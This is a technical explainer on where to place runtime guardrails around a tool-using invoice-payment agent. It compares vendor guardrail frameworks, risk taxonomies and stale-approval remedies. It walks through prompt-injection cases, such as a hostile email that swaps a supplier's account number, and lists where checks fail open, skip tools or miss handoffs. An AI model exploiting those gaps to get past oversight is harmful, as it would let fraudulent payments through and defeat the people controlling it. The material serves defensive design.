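| Request | Input and dialog rails | PromptGuard 2 | Input guardrail | User input | Prompt check | `input` |
| Retrieved content | Retrieval rails | PromptGuard 2 | Tool guardrail, after the call | Tool response | Prompt check, if tagged | `rag_context` |
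| Reasoning and plan | – | AlignmentCheck | – | – | – | – |
| Proposed tool call | Execution rails, or schema check in IORails | CodeShield (code only), custom scanners | Tool guardrail, before the call; human approval | Tool call | – | – |
| Execution | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Returned result | Execution rails, or structure check in IORails | PromptGuard 2 | Tool guardrail, after the call | Tool response | Prompt check, if tagged | – |
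| Final reply | Output rails | Custom scanners | Output guardrail | Output | Response check | `output` |

The execution row is empty because all these checks, including NVIDIA's "execution" rails, run before or after the action. A limit that applies while a payment is in progress would have to come from the payment tool or the bank.

### Documented exceptions

A filled cell means only that a checkpoint exists. Toyoda, Leung and U point out in *guardscope* (2026) that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through its checkpoint, and the vendors' documentation lists many actions that don't pass through one.

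In OpenAI's SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a manager agent reads the invoices and passes them to a payments agent, an input guardrail on the payments agent would never run, even though that agent moves the money. OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

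Tool guardrails also have exceptions. They cover function tools, which developers define in their own code, but not hosted tools or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and patching files. These are among the most powerful tools an agent can have. OpenAI also exempts handoffs, in which one agent transfers the task to another, because they run through separate code. Arcjet, a security vendor, reports that tool guardrails can cover tools from local servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, but not hosted MCP tools.

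NeMo's exceptions depend on how a team connects its agent. If the application runs the tools itself through the LangChain framework, the results skip the input rails, and NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that the system trusts them by default. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a tool returns "BOMB ME" as a client's ID, and the phrase appears in the model's answer unless output rails are added to the input rails, in which case the user gets a refusal. Output rails protect the person reading the answer, but they can't stop a payment that a hostile tool result triggered earlier.

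NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a closer connection that runs the rails before and after every model call in a LangChain agent. The rails check only the text of each message, not the arguments of tool calls, so an agent could email a Social Security number without any rail checking the email's body. Responses that consist of a tool call often have no text, which some output rails flag as a violation, so NVIDIA suggests turning output rails off for agents that call tools. The middleware also ignores any changes that rails make to a message. If a rail removes personal data, the agent continues with the original message.

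In Foundry, tool checks work only with the eight tools that Microsoft lists as supporting moderation, including Azure Functions, OpenAPI and browser automation. Agent guardrails cover only agents built in Foundry's own agent service. An agent's guardrail completely replaces that of its underlying model, so a lenient agent guardrail can weaken the protection the model already had.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether agents can use "spotlighting", a technique that marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. The guided set-up enables spotlighting for agents that call external tools. But according to the overview of Foundry's guardrails, spotlighting is unavailable for agents, and unsupported controls don't take effect. A team that follows the guided set-up should test whether spotlighting has any effect.

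### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check finishes before the step it guards begins. A parallel check starts with that step and interrupts it if there is a problem. Parallel checks are attractive because blocking takes time. Foundry's scans add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point. For an invoice agent that makes three payments, and so has ten inputs and outputs, the total is between half a second and a second. That delay seems acceptable for an agent that moves money, though it could matter in a live conversation.

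In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's SDK, input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a guardrail trips. A guardrail that correctly rejects a request could therefore stop the run only after the agent has made a payment. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the guardrail to finish. Guardrails that check tool calls don't have this problem because they always run before the tool.

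NVIDIA's experimental version of the same idea is less risky for agents. *Speculative Generation* describes an option that lets the model start writing while the input rails run, and the library discards the text if a rail blocks the input. IORails leaves the application to run tools, so a discarded response wastes computing but doesn't trigger actions such as payments.

A separate setting lets NeMo run several rails in parallel with each other. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns of errors when one rail modifies the input. For example, one rail might remove an account number while another is still checking the original message, and the result would depend on which finished first.

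Streaming, where the user sees an answer as the model writes it, creates a similar problem at the last stage. By default, NeMo sends the user each chunk of about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) before the output rails check it. If a rail then blocks it, the stream stops, but the user has already seen the chunk. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* documents a setting, `stream_first: False`, that checks each chunk before sending it, which adds a delay. IORails treats tool calls more strictly than text. It collects the fragments of a call, validates the whole call at the end of the stream, and releases it only if it passes.

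### When the check itself fails

A guardrail can crash, time out or return a verdict that the harness can't read. It has failed open if the action then goes ahead, and failed closed if the action stops. An invoice agent's guardrails should normally fail closed, because a late payment is easier to fix than a stolen one.

NVIDIA documents this in the most detail. The tool checks in IORails fail closed, and they run locally, so they don't depend on an outside service. When a rail can't reach an outside service it needs, the user gets a different error message from the one for a policy violation. The application can then retry after an outage without retrying requests that a rail blocked.

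NVIDIA's *Release Notes* record that, as of version 0.24.0, output rails in IORails fail closed during streaming if a check breaks down. The same version stopped treating unreadable verdicts from content-safety models as passes. It also fixed a server function that returned a pass when the requested rails couldn't run. A team on an older version may therefore have logged passes for text that no rail judged.

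Configuration errors can still switch checks off. If a developer misspells the name of a tool check, NeMo falls back to the default engine, which doesn't have those checks, and only logs a warning. Setting `require_iorails=True` turns the fallback into an error.

OpenAI advises that cybersecurity agents fail closed if a review times out or is unavailable, but developers have to build this into their own harness. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library has an option, `raise_guardrail_errors`, that raises an exception when a check fails to run. OpenAI distinguishes this exception from a tripwire, which means the check ran and found a violation.

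A team using LlamaFirewall or Foundry will probably have to test what happens when a classifier fails, by cutting the connection to it and checking whether `pay` still runs. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck needs a key for an outside service, and Meta's usage guide doesn't cover what happens when that service is down. Microsoft's overview of Foundry guardrails doesn't cover classifier failures either, although Microsoft's Agent Control Specification includes rules for them.

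A guardrail's requirements can also specify what it does when it fails. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source guardrail that returns "review" whenever its language-model judge is unreachable or its own code throws an exception. "Review" sends the action to a person or a second policy instead of letting it run, and 13 automated tests check that this and related safeguards still work.

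The guardrails in any-guardrail's catalogue handle failures differently. Some flag the content when they can't parse their model's answer, but leave the risk score empty. An application that checks only the score could treat the empty value as safe, so it should check the verdict first.

### Catching the changed account number

A scanner for injected instructions can catch the attacker's email only if the email contains an instruction. In LlamaFirewall, this scanner would be PromptGuard 2, if the developer applies it to tool results. In Foundry, it would be the scan for indirect attacks at the tool-response point, provided the mailbox is among the tools Foundry can moderate, for instance through OpenAPI. Either scanner may still miss a politely worded notice of new bank details, because genuine suppliers send such notices too.

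If the email only shows a false account number, AlignmentCheck is unlikely to help either, because the agent would still be paying a supplier's invoice, as the manager asked. Foundry's nearest equivalent, "task adherence", which the guided set-up adds for agents that take consequential actions, has the same problem. The remaining check is the comparison with the supplier records.

In OpenAI's SDK, a tool guardrail on `pay` can read the payee and account number from the call, look up the supplier and reject the call if the account number doesn't match the supplier's record. It could also return a message with instructions for the agent to report the mismatch to the manager. Because the guardrail is attached to the tool, it runs whichever agent calls `pay`, as long as `pay` is a function tool. The developer has to write the lookup, which should use records that the agent can't edit. Otherwise,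 the email could lead the agent to change the records before calling `pay`.

In NeMo, an execution rail could do the same lookup, provided that NeMo itself runs the payment action. IORails doesn't support custom actions, and its schema check would normally accept any well-formed account number. But JSON Schema can also restrict an argument to a list of permitted values. Applications can declare new tools with each request, so the harness could fill this list with the account numbers in the supplier records, and the rail would then block the attacker's. The same schema could enforce the £2,000 limit. But a simple list wouldn't link each account to its owner, so a payment to the wrong supplier's account would still pass. The model would also receive every account number on the list.

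With Bedrock or any-guardrail, the developer would have to add the lookup to the harness, just before it runs `pay`. With any-guardrail, a check that reads retrieved documents could even give false reassurance, because many such checks test for groundedness, meaning whether an answer agrees with its sources. If the agent reported that it had paid the account shown on the invoice, a groundedness check would find that the numbers in the report and the email match.

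## Turning risks and policies into requirements that can be checked

A tool guardrail on `pay` runs whatever code the developer attaches to it, so the developer still has to decide what the code should check. This calls for a requirement, which is a statement about the agent's behaviour that each run either meets or breaks.

The requirement determines the stage at which to check it, and two requirements for the same task may belong at different stages. "No payment may reach £2,000" can be checked at the proposed call, where the exact amount first appears. "The manager must hear about every invoice the agent held back" can only be checked in the final reply, because the agent could mention a held invoice at any point until the end. A team that installed one guardrail at each of the seven stages might still check neither requirement.

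Requirements can come from catalogues of what goes wrong with agents, or from policies that an organisation already has.

### Three labels for each risk

*AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren, Qian and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, contains one of the more careful catalogues. The team objects to flat lists that put "prompt injection" next to "unauthorised access", because prompt injection is a way for a risk to enter, while unauthorised access happens later. Their taxonomy gives every unsafe run three separate labels.

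| Label | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Risk source: where the risk enters (8) | From the user: malicious instruction or jailbreak, direct prompt injection. From what the agent observes: indirect prompt injection, unreliable information. From tools: malicious tool description, malicious tool, corrupted tool output. From the agent: its own errors |
| Failure mode: how the agent goes wrong (14) | In behaviour: unconfirmed or over-privileged action, flawed planning, wrong tool parameters, choice of a malicious tool, use of a tool in the wrong context, failure to validate tool output, insecure interaction, departure from procedure or inaction, wasteful execution. In output: offensive content, instructions for harmful or illegal acts, malicious code, unauthorised disclosure, false or unverified information |
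| Real-world harm: what follows (10) | Privacy, financial, security, physical, psychological, reputational, societal (such as misinformation), public services, fairness, loss of function or opportunity |

The labels are harder to keep apart than they look in the table. The paper classes unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction but as a failure mode in its taxonomy chapter.

The taxonomy separates the two versions of the invoice fraud by risk source. If the email contains a hidden instruction, the source is indirect prompt injection. If it only shows a false account number, the closest source is unreliable information. The harm is financial in both cases. The failure mode is less clear, because a payment to the wrong account could count as a wrong parameter, a failure to validate what the mailbox tool returned, or an unconfirmed action that spends money.

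### How well models assign the labels

AgentDoG is also the name of the team's guard models, which they trained on runs with these labels. They tested the models on ATBench, a benchmark of trajectories, which are full records of a run's requests, tool calls, results and replies. The first version had 500 trajectories, half of them safe. Language models wrote the trajectories, and four models voted on the labels. People then reviewed all 227 cases where the four disagreed about safety, and a fifth of the rest.

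The best AgentDoG model, with 4 billion parameters, classified 92.8% of the trajectories correctly, compared with 90.0% for GPT-5.2. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged no safe trajectories but caught only 6.8% of the unsafe ones. Diagnosing unsafe trajectories was much harder than detecting them. A version of AgentDoG trained for diagnosis identified the right source in 82.0% of unsafe trajectories, the right harm in 58.4% and the right failure mode in 32.4%.

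These scores dropped on a harder test. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the benchmark to 1,000 trajectories and made them longer, with some risks that appear early and take effect several turns later. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 64.0%. It identified 16.5% of failure modes, while GPT-5.4 identified 13.5%.

The labels are part of the problem. Human annotators agreed on the failure mode only 67.3% of the time. When reviewers audited the whole enlarged benchmark, they changed 5 verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", but they corrected 165 finer labels in 129 trajectories, about a quarter of the unsafe ones. ATBench also allows only one label per dimension, so an annotator has to choose between "wrong parameter" and "failure to validate" for our payment, even though both apply.

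*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) kept the three dimensions and added categories for particular settings, and *AgentDoG2* (2026) expanded them in November to 18 sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms. Some new categories concern permissions, such as relying on an old authorisation without checking that it still holds. Others concern follow-up duties, such as revoking temporary access once a task is over. An agent breaks a follow-up duty by finishing without doing what was required, so a guardrail that judges tool calls one at a time can't detect the failure.

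The accompanying benchmark, ATBench-Pro, averages 49 tool calls per run. GPT-6.1-Sol identified the failure mode in 40.8% of unsafe runs, the highest score of any model tested. It correctly classified 62.7% of all runs as safe or unsafe, only slightly more than the roughly 60% that a guardrail would get right by calling every run safe. However, it did find many of the unsafe runs.

### Risk labels and guardrail labels

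A risk label describes a run that went wrong, while a guardrail label describes what a check reads, when it runs and what it can stop. The two do not match one to one. Comparing the account number with the supplier records stops the fraudulent payment whether it came from an injected instruction or a false number, without having to identify which. Conversely, "financial harm" could mean a wrong account, a wrong amount or a second payment of the same invoice, and each needs its own check.

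Risk labels also ignore when the information exists. *AgentDoG* defines a trajectory as a series of steps *t*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ), each with an action and the observation that followed, and the verdict is:

unsafe ⇔ Unsafe(*t*ᵢ) holds for at least one *i*

A verdict on a finished trajectory can help an investigator or supply training data, but it comes too late to stop an action such as a payment. *AgentDoG2* therefore includes a separate family of models that judge individual steps before the agent executes them.

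The risk taxonomy helps guardrail designers most when they use it to write requirements. They can go through its eight original sources of risk and ask what must still be true of a payment if the email is hostile, the mailbox tool returns corrupted text, or the model makes a mistake. One good requirement for all three cases is that the money goes to the account on file.

### From a policy to a control

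Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, set goals like accountability and risk reduction. A company can satisfy such a standard without having a working check on what its agent does. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, by the independent researcher Christopher Koch, proposes a method for turning such goals into checks. It distinguishes four things that people often confuse: the objective, the technical controls that serve it, the runtime guardrails among those controls, and the evidence that the controls exist and ran.

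The method has five steps:

1. Extract the objective from a standard or an internal policy, such as "ensure access is authorised and auditable".
2. Rewrite it as a control with seven named parts.
3. Score how suitable it is for enforcement at runtime.
4. Assign it to one or more layers: governance, design, runtime or assurance.
5. Name the evidence the control will produce and the person or team responsible for it.

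Koch writes the control from step 2 as a tuple:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

Here *a* is whoever acts, *x* is the kind of action, *r* is the resource or outside effect involved, and φ is the condition that must hold. The decision δ is to allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log the action. The last two parts are the evidence ε and the owner *o*, so step 5 is mostly a check that both are filled in.

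For the account number in the invoice example, *a* is the invoice agent, *x* is a call to `pay` and *r* is the company's bank balance. The condition φ is that the account number in the call matches the one in the supplier's record. If it doesn't, δ is to deny the payment and escalate to a person. The evidence is a log entry with both account numbers, and the owner might be the head of accounts payable. Writing a policy out this way makes it easy to see when it is too vague. For example, "be careful with supplier payments" contains no condition that could be used as φ.

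Step 3 uses six criteria. A control suits runtime enforcement if:

- someone must prevent the harm before the action runs;
- software can observe the relevant facts in advance;
- the policy can be a crisp rule;
- the decision needs little social or ethical judgement;
- mistakes are hard to undo;
- logs can show clearly what the control did.

The more of these six criteria a control fails, the stronger the case for placing it elsewhere. Koch doesn't weight the criteria or say how many a control must meet. In the text, but not in the rubric, he also requires the intervention to be operationally tolerable. This matters because a rule can meet all six criteria and still hold up so many genuine payments that staff switch it off.

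### Where five procurement rules end up

Koch applies the method to an agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. Two of its five rules are strong candidates for runtime checks: only approved vendors may receive orders, and purchases above €5,000 need human approval. Both checks are simple comparisons of facts available before the order goes out.

The rule that the agent may use only the systems it needs for procurement belongs first in the design stage, where developers can give the agent narrow credentials. A runtime check can then authorise particular tools and actions. Koch points out that a list of approved vendors is much easier to enforce if the agent has only procurement tools.

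Koch splits the rule that all changes must be attributable and replayable between runtime, when the software has to record events, and assurance, when somebody reviews the records. The remaining rule, that supplier rankings should be fair, explainable and contestable, scores low for runtime enforcement. He assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. More generally, he sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person by default.

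The vendor rule also shows how a sound method can produce an inadequate check. Suppose a company adapted it to payments and required that every payee be an approved vendor. The fraudulent £1,840 payment would pass, because it names an approved vendor. Koch proposes that an evaluation measure, among other things, "policy fidelity", which is whether a control preserves the meaning of the original objective. His paper is a proposal with a worked example, and he leaves that evaluation to future work.

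### When the translation is wrong

Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies, are also most concerned about losing the meaning of a policy. Only 8 of the studies focus on the specification, although every later check depends on it. Many formal tools need requirements written in logic. Few people who write company policies can write logic, so researchers have tried having language models translate the policies.

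The models are good at producing formulas that a computer can read. According to Dantas and colleagues, leading models write valid formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, more than 90% of the time. But a valid formula may not mean what the person meant. Take the instruction "check the account before paying", for a run with one invoice. A model might translate it as:

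G(*pay* → F *check*)

G means "always" and F means "now or at some later point", so the formula requires a check at or after every payment. An agent that pays first and checks afterwards satisfies it. An agent that checks first and then pays breaks it, unless it checks again. The correct version is:

(¬*pay*) W *check*

It means no payment happens until a check has happened. Both formulas are valid and mention the same two events. A verifier that used the first would report no violation even if the agent paid the attacker and only then looked up the account. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, because the verifier works correctly but proves the wrong property.

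The best-known measurement comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models turn descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a language that conventional planning software can read. *Planetarium* converted each answer and the correct version into graphs of objects and facts, filled in whatever the goals left implicit, and checked whether the graphs matched. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were readable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A planner could therefore find a plan for the wrong problem in roughly 70% of cases.

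That percentage is weak evidence about current models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the tasks were puzzles rather than safety policies. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence "very low", their bottom grade. The more durable lesson is that the score depends on the test, since GPT-4o would have scored 94.4% if Zuo and colleagues had only checked whether a planner found a solution.

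Asking the user about unclear phrases makes translations more accurate. The review cites NL2Spec, which does this for temporal logic and got 44.4% of translations right before the user's input and 86.1% after. Those figures come from a different benchmark than the PDDL results, so the two can't be compared directly. For a new kind of task, there may be no correct version to check a translation against, because the specification under test is the only formal description anyone has written.

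The review proposes a partial solution in which software takes two candidate translations and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies only one of them. For the formulas above, it would find "pay, then check". The finance manager can say whether that sequence is acceptable without reading logic. The review also recommends that teams treat specifications like code, with version control, tests and review by colleagues.

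The review's evidence on specification is weaker than its confident conclusion suggests. One person selected the studies. When three of the authors later repeated part of the screening, all three rejected three of the included papers on translating language into logic, including NL2Spec, because these papers concern translation in general rather than agents' plans. The authors kept the papers anyway because their category for such translation depends on them.

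### Requirements for the invoice agent

The finance manager's policy is "pay only genuine invoices under £2,000". As a single rule, it does badly on Koch's criteria because "genuine" calls for judgement. But an accounts department mostly uses the word to mean a set of separate facts, many of which the company already has on record. The following five requirements cover the policy and the duty to report back.

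| Requirement | Evidence needed | Earliest stage where it all exists | Can a rule decide? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. The payment is below £2,000 | The limit and the amount in the call | Proposed tool call | Yes |
| B. The account is the one on file for that supplier | Payee and account in the call, supplier records | Proposed tool call | Yes; a person resolves mismatches |
| C. The company ordered and received what the invoice charges for | The invoice, purchase orders, delivery records | Retrieved content | Yes, if the invoice matches an order; otherwise a person decides |
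| D. Nobody has already paid the invoice | Invoice number, payment ledger | Retrieved content, and again at the proposed tool call | Yes, if `pay` receives the invoice number |
| E. The report lists every invoice held back, with the reason | Guardrail logs, the drafted reply | Final reply | The list, yes; the accuracy of the reasons may need a model or a person |

Requirement A doesn't specify whether the limit includes VAT or whether the agent may settle a £3,600 invoice in two payments of £1,800, so the manager has to decide. If the limit applies to the invoice, the guardrail has to match each payment to its invoice, which it can't do from `pay(payee, account, amount)`. Requirement D has the same problem. Before a runtime check can work for either requirement, `pay` needs a fourth argument for the invoice number, so that the harness can look up the total and any earlier payments.

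For B, the harness could compare the bank details on the invoice with the supplier records as soon as the email arrives. This would give an early warning but wouldn't replace the check at the tool call. When the bank details differ, a rule can stop the payment but can't distinguish fraud from a supplier that has changed banks. A member of staff would have to phone the supplier on the number already on file, not the one in the email.

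C depends on text that an attacker may have written. A rule that matches order numbers returns the same result for the same input, but that input may come from a model's reading of a scanned invoice, and a fraudster who has seen earlier correspondence can quote a real order number. D needs its second check because the agent might call `pay` twice for one invoice in the same run, after the ledger had shown it as unpaid.

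E is a follow-up duty of the kind that *AgentDoG2* added to its taxonomy. It also reveals any genuine invoice that a scanner removed by mistake. The guardrails must record what they remove, because the model can't report an email it never received.

The fraudulent £1,840 invoice could meet every requirement except B. It is under the limit, it may quote a real order, nobody has paid it, and the agent would report the payment accurately. Checks like B are rare in the research. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compare by safety domain, only one tests whether the identifiers an agent supplies are genuine, and it does so only partly.

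A dishonest employee could defeat all five comparisons by creating a false supplier, a matching order and a delivery record before the invoice arrived, because the invoice would then match the false records. Companies guard against this by having different people approve suppliers and orders, and by auditing the records later. Human workflow and assurance therefore cover this part of what "genuine" means.

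## Placing guardrails on the pipeline and finding the gaps

Each of the five requirements for the invoice agent has an earliest stage at which a check can decide it. The harm behind it has a last stage at which anyone can still prevent it. A guardrail that runs before the first point lacks the facts, and one that runs after the second can only report what happened. This gives a procedure for placing guardrails:

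1. List the requirements.
2. For each one, mark the earliest stage *e* at which all the evidence exists.
3. Mark the last stage *l* at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm.
4. Place at least one check at a stage *s* where *e* ≤ *s* ≤ *l*.
5. Look for requirements with no check in that range, and for requirements where *e* comes after *l*.

For step 2, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace an agent's evidence and actions, says a check on a proposed call can test whether the user wanted the action, whether the arguments are well formed, and whether sensitive values come from trusted sources. Side effects only become visible after execution. Step 3 depends on the tool. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by whether they change the outside world and whether another action can undo the change at a reasonable cost. For a bank transfer, *l* is the last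 moment before the bank carries it out.

If *e* comes after *l*, no guardrail can help and the team has to change the system. The team can make the evidence available earlier, for example by adding the invoice number to the arguments of `pay`. It can also delay the harm. If payments wait in a queue for an hour before the bank receives them, a check on the whole batch can still stop them.

A guardrail can often run at any of several stages. An early check saves the agent pointless work, but a late check uses more current information, so the late check should determine whether a payment goes through.

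### The grid for the invoice agent

The grid below assumes that `pay` takes an invoice number and that the harness compares each call with the supplier records, the purchase orders and the payment ledger. "Check" marks a deciding check, and "warning" marks an optional early comparison. "Open" marks a stage where a guardrail could still prevent the harm but the team has none.

| Stage | A. Under £2,000 | B. Account on file | C. Ordered and received | D. Not already paid | E. Held invoices reported |
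| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Retrieved content | Warning | Warning | Check | Warning | Log removals |
| Reasoning and plan | Warning | Warning | – | Warning | – |
| Proposed tool call | Check | Check | Confirm that the invoice passed | Check | Log refusals |
| Execution | Open | Open | Open | Open | – |
| Returned result | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late | – |
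| Final reply | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late | Check |

A team that filtered only the request and the final reply would have no useful check on A to D, because every cell for them in those two rows is "too early" or "too late". The plan row has no deciding checks, which is acceptable because the later call contains the exact values. The four open cells are more worrying. Between the harness's approval and the bank's transfer, the supplier's record may change, or a second call may pay the same invoice.

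The grid covers only the listed requirements and the payments that reach the checks. Each row also represents a single moment, so the grid doesn't show what can go wrong between rows.

### From the plan to the call's arguments

A plan to "pay the regular supplier" is consistent with any account number, so the tool call itself needs a check. *ToolSafe*, by Mou and colleagues, sorts unsafe calls by their cause (a malicious user or an injected instruction) and by their form (a harmful tool, or a harmless tool with risky arguments). In the invoice fraud with a hidden instruction, the cause is an injected instruction and the form is a harmless tool with risky arguments.

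The team trained a guard model, TS-Guard, to judge three things before each call: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack in the history, and whether the call is safe. During training, the model lost a third of its reward for each wrong judgement. On a set of 1,220 AgentDojo calls, GPT-4o flagged most of the safe ones. TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls in the same set, and its accuracy of 91.7% implies that it flagged about 7% of the safe ones. It did even better on a second set, but its training data included other parts of the benchmark that set came from.

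A guardrail's effect also depends on how the pipeline responds to its verdict. Mou and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent tasks from AgentDojo under attack. Without a guardrail, the attacks succeeded 56.2% of the time and the agent completed 26.9% of its real tasks. When TS-Guard ran inside LlamaFirewall, which stops the whole run, the attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time, but the agent completed only 20.8% of its tasks. When the harness instead returned TS-Guard's reasons to the agent and let it continue, the attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time and the agent completed 42.8% of its tasks. The reasons seem to matter, since in another test attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time when the agent received only a safety rating and 7.0% when it received the full explanation.

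Oracle's researchers found a less favourable trade-off when they compared ToolSafe with their own *MAS-Guard*. ToolSafe cut successful attacks on a newer agent model from 27.1% to 10.6%, but the agent then completed too few harmless tasks to meet the team's standard.

TS-Guard also can't catch a false account number when the supplier's real one appears nowhere in the request, the history or the tool descriptions.

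Agents also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu et al., 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as finance, email and customer service. In 398 scenarios the tools worked normally, and in the other 182 they returned errors, incomplete data, injected instructions or similar problems. A scenario counted as a success only if both the tool calls and the answer were right. The best combination of model and software framework averaged 74.8%.

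The most common failure for all six models was leaving out a required call, such as creating a meeting without first looking for conflicts. This accounted for 52% to 57% of failures in three models and 36% to 48% in the others. GPT-OSS-120B had some of the lowest scores and left out calls about as often as GPT-5.2 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest score, did so less often. These figures fit poorly with Naik and colleagues' view that such omissions are the main weakness of stronger models. Invalid or missing arguments made up 4.5% to 16.6% of failures.

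The paper's guardrails check tool-call arguments and look for skipped tools and needless calls, and the agent gets up to two retries. With Claude Opus 4.5, they rescued 30 of 151 failed scenarios (19.9%) and caused 2 of the 429 successful ones (0.5%) to fail. That raises the success rate modestly, from 74.0% to 78.8%. The paper calls the guardrails "rule-based", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes all three judgements. The same model also helped write the scenarios and graded the results, so the guardrails and the grader may miss the same errors. However, the grader agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 sampled cases.

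Even these guardrails miss some omitted calls. They run only when the agent makes a tool call, so nothing triggers them if the agent skips the last required call and goes straight to its answer. Checks on single calls miss unmet follow-up requirements for the same reason.

### From the call to its effect

The effect of a tool call depends on more than its text. Suppose the bank carries out a payment but its confirmation gets lost. The agent receives an error and calls `pay` again with the same arguments. If the payment tool recognises the invoice number, it ignores the second call. Otherwise it pays the supplier again, bringing the total to £3,680. A guardrail that checks only the arguments can't distinguish between these two kinds of tool.

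The Model Context Protocol lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry. Only 12.9% had a meaningful label for whether they were destructive. Many more had a value in that field, but it is meaningless for read-only tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers instead and found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no safety labels. Only 26% of the tools in the census had none, perhaps because one publisher accounts for a large share of that census.

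A tool with missing labels may still be safe, since it may reject duplicate calls even if no label says so. But a harness that uses these labels to decide which calls to check would often lack the information it needs. The team should test what a repeated call to `pay` does.

### Approvals that go out of date

A finance manager approves a payment at 10:00. Five minutes later a colleague blocks the supplier, and at 10:10 the agent sends the payment with exactly the arguments she approved. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) calls this an invalid commit: a well-formed, previously authorised call takes effect when the current state no longer permits it. The paper proposes two measures, where *z* is the state at the moment the action takes effect:

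invalid-commit rate = Pr[commit | *z* is invalid]

valid retention = Pr[commit | *z* is valid]

A guardrail that refuses every payment scores a perfect 0 on the first and a useless 0 on the second.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) labelled 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo by hand and found 56 in which a later call relies on something an earlier call read. An attacker or a colleague could change the relevant file or record between the two calls.

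They tried a defence at each of three stages. Rewriting the user's prompt reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own runs, mainly because it judged tools by their descriptions and ignored the task. The third defence merged the two calls into one tool, which cut the time between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the Slack tasks. With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. (Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why this baseline is so far below 55 of 66.)

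Merging suits the invoice agent well. If `pay` looks up the supplier and submits the payment in one operation, the record has almost no time to change. Browsing agents need similar care. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that a web page can change between when an agent picks a button and when it clicks.

How fast an approval goes stale depends on the environment. *Approved Too Late* (2026) re-ran verdicts after a fixed delay in five simulated systems that adjust their own behaviour. Between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts changed, depending on the system. The paper proposes that every approval come with a rule for checking whether it is still valid when used, and a fallback for when it has expired. A harness can apply such a rule only if it has kept the facts behind the approval, a point *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes about long-running business cases.

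Human approval makes the delay longer, and some frameworks don't protect the approved action while the run is paused. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that the OpenAI Agents SDK ties an approval to one exact set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if they differ. LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments the saved run contains when it resumes, so anyone who can edit the saved run can change the payment after the manager has approved it. In five of the audited configurations, rolling back the saved run let an action execute twice on one approval.

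*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a remedy called EffectMatch that closely fits the open cells in the grid. It turns an approval into a right to perform one action once, and only while the conditions at the time of approval still hold. In the paper's example, someone approves payment of invoice 4711, the company then blocks the vendor, and that change cancels the approval. The system also marks the approval as used just before sending a payment, so a retry or a parallel worker can't use it again.

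### Delegation to other agents

Suppose one agent reads the invoices and asks a second agent to make the payments. The second agent receives only a payee, an account and an amount. If an invoice came in a suspicious email, it doesn't see that email, so a guardrail around the second agent has nothing unusual to detect.

*MAS-Guard* adds checks on the messages between agents. For each agent, the application's owner writes a "charter" that sets out its role, its permitted capabilities, and the messages it may send and accept. A "control plane" specifies which agents may talk to each other. Ordinary code checks the routes, message formats and capabilities, and a language model judges whether the content of a message suits the agent's role. In one test run, a request for one student's quiz grew into a request for access to every student's records, which the local guardrail allowed but the charter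 check blocked.

The team switched off parts of the system to measure how much each contributed. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against agents using GPT-5.6-Terra, both across all six benchmarks combined and on ACIArena alone, where injected instructions spread from agent to agent.

| Guardrails switched on | All benchmarks | ACIArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Checks inside each agent | 7.8% | 23.8% |
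| Coded checks between agents | 26.4% | 22.3% |
| Model-based checks between agents | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| All | 4.8% | 11.0% |

The checks inside each agent provided most of the protection overall but almost none against attacks that spread between agents. Coded checks on messages helped little in either case, presumably because a harmful message can still follow an approved route and use an approved format.

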